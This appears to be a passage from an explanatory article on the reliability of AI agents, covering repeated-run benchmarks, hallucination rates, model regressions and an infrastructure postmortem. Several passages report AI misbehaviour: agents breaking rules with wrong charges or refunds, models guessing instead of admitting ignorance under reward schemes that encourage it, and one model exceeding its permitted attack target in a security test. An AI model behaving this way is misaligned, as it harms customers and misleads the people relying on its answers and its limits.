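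### Has reliability kept pace with ability?

Rabanser's team at Princeton University, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, but the team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

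The team had each agent try every task five times. It also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Language models normally pick each word at random from the likely ones, so the team turned this randomness off where it could. Results still varied between runs, partly because chips add numbers in a different order when a server is busy, which changes the rounding.

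The team used twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. For consistency of outcome, each task scores

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent, if useless.

In the final results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy climbed steadily over two years, while reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on the GAIA benchmark.

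Agents that were reliable in one way were not always reliable in others. Most coped well with broken tools, but rewording the instructions hurt several of them. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed to be 80% sure, they were right closer to 80% of the time. They did much less well at telling which tasks they had failed. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75 on that measure, where guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent tied for last. Newer models broke rules less often, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

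The slow rise in reliability depends partly on how the team defined reliability. An agent's consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36 when it goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five, though its users are better off. The least accurate of the 15 agents had the fifth-best score for consistency of outcome. The team deliberately separated accuracy, meaning how often an agent fails, from reliability, meaning how it fails. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will complete a job every time needs both measures.

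In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong. They don't expect agents to become perfectly reliable in three years, as a straight-line extension of the recent trend would suggest, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. In their view, agents doing high-stakes work alone would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

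### Newer models on repeated runs

The newest models in the Princeton study are from mid-2026. Researchers have since run newer models on each task many times. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers audits, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers business workflows, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers work with customer records. The last column of the table gives the expected result if every attempt at every task were equally likely to succeed.

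| Benchmark | Model | Runs | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Expected if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 67% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58% | 47% | under 0.1% |
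| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 86% | 78% | 63% |

Real models do far better than the random case because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. In the business workflows, Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts and never passed 106 others. Consistency also depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra lost only 11 points over 20 runs of the workflows but 31 points over eight runs of the audits.

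Some newer evidence goes against the Princeton finding. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which covers long chains of dependent software calls, frontier models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when they had to succeed five times out of five, while a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 26.3 points lower. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models at tracing the causes of faults and found that the stronger one, Sol, was better than the weaker one, Luna, mostly because it was more reliable. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but Sol solved 7–8% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 32–36% for Luna.

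The best model for a job can depend on whether anyone will check the result. On the hard programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can test several attempts would do better with Opus, but Astra would be the better choice if the first attempt has to be right.

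Models also still fail on some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in groups of four related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but only 80.5–92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

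Most of that drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each right 96–98% of the time would all be right 85–92% of the time. The team chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so models may fail less often on other easy questions. Still, each task has one clear answer that almost anyone can find. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

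### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it should admit that it does not know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it gave wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30, and a rate of 4% would mean about one.

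Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning-effort setting, had a rate of 59%, according to the firm's November announcement, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. These were roughly the extremes among leading models in autumn 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore among the models most likely to guess on hard questions, even though it came first for consistency on easy ones.

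The firm's overall score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. Its guessing rate, the share of the remaining 21% that it answers incorrectly, is therefore about 57%. Despite this rate, it ranks first because it answers more questions correctly.

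A gap this wide between leading models suggests that guessing depends partly on what developers reward. Knowledge alone can't explain the gap, because LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, guesses only 8% of the time. Google's models have also changed within a year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the original version of the benchmark because of its accuracy, though it still guessed often, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

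A simple calculation shows how a reward can produce guessing. Suppose a model in training earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and loses c points for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is p, answering pays whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1, it does so only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. Developers can therefore calculate the penalty from the confidence they require, which is a small piece of design theory. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right on each question, and the Princeton team found agents weak at a similar task. A high penalty also makes the model withhold some right answers, so a developer might reasonably choose a lower one for a brainstorming tool than for a medical one.

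### What changes after release

Users who have learned a model's habits may have to learn new ones when the developer replaces it. In the customer-records benchmark, GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol each failed 104 of 555 tasks, but only 65 of the failures were the same. A business that switched models would have seen 39 tasks start working and 39 stop. Some of these 78 changes are ordinary variation between runs, since 30 outcomes changed when the researchers ran Gemini 3.8 Flash twice.

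A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on identical tasks with matched settings. GPT-5.6 did worse on both single and repeated runs. Toloka collected the two sets of results at different times, so it could not rule out a change in the provider's systems.

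Other changes make failures less harmful. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large improvement on a failure the company knew about, but results across a wider set of tasks are less reassuring. In Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), a test of 12 models that GPT-6 Astra led, agents had safety failures in 15.7% of 53,100 runs.

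Quality can change even when the model does not. In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the trouble to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how servers shared the load raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
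- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the middle of a reply.
- New code for choosing words exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide this bug. In August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on.

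About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began, but the fix took longer to reach every platform.

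### Does the missing theory cause the unreliability?

Anthropic's faults were ordinary software errors and the model's parameters were fine, so a complete theory of how networks learn would not have prevented them. The lack of a theory may have made the errors harder to notice. Someone can check the figures from a payroll program, but nobody had specified exactly how good Claude's replies should be, so the damage looked like normal variation.

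Conventionally designed software also fails, and the most reliable software depends on more than theory. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, using narrow tasks, exact requirements and years of checking. Software engineers began by counting defects and estimating failure rates, and developed formal models of reliability later. They define reliability as the probability that software works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This requires agreement on what counts as a failure, how people will use the system and what conditions it will meet. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents have none of these yet.

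Models are unreliable partly because some tasks are open-ended. Reliability improved more in τ-bench's simulated airline, where an agent chooses from a short list of actions, than on GAIA, where it can go anywhere on the web. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-endedness explains the difference, but note that the benchmarks differ in other ways. Models from several companies also miscount mugs, a task that is not open-ended.

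Commercial haste probably matters too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that within hours OpenAI had changed the model's reported hallucination rate, on its own measure, from 4.2% to 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the model's performance. A company still correcting its figures on launch day has left little time for checking. The low guessing rates of Google's models also suggest that some unreliability persists because other developers have prioritized different goals.

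Engineers can also build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, the majority answer from five runs will be right 99% of the time. Voting requires no theory of the agent, but it fails when errors repeat. It would not have helped Claude Opus 5 with the 106 workflows it failed on all 20 attempts. Voting is also little use for actions such as sending money, where a wrong first attempt has already done the harm.

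Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Run the same parameters on two independent systems | Failures on only one system |
| Open-ended tasks | Give one model the same job as a free request and as a fixed procedure | Failures mostly on the free request |
| Haste | Give developers several more months with existing methods before release | Failures fall sharply |
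| No design theory | Use a closed task, correct software and ample time, then redesign the model from an explanation of its errors | Failures persist until the redesign, then fall by about the amount predicted |

OpenAI did something like the first experiment when it replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations and traced most of its largest forecasting errors to its test software.

Nobody has run the last experiment on a frontier model. The closest is the Alignment Research Center's work on a tiny network trained to pick the second-largest of ten numbers. There was no pressure from customers to release it, and a programmer could write a perfect solution in a few lines, yet the trained network still makes mistakes. A version researchers designed by hand from a partial explanation makes about a fifth as many, although its larger size may account for some of the improvement.
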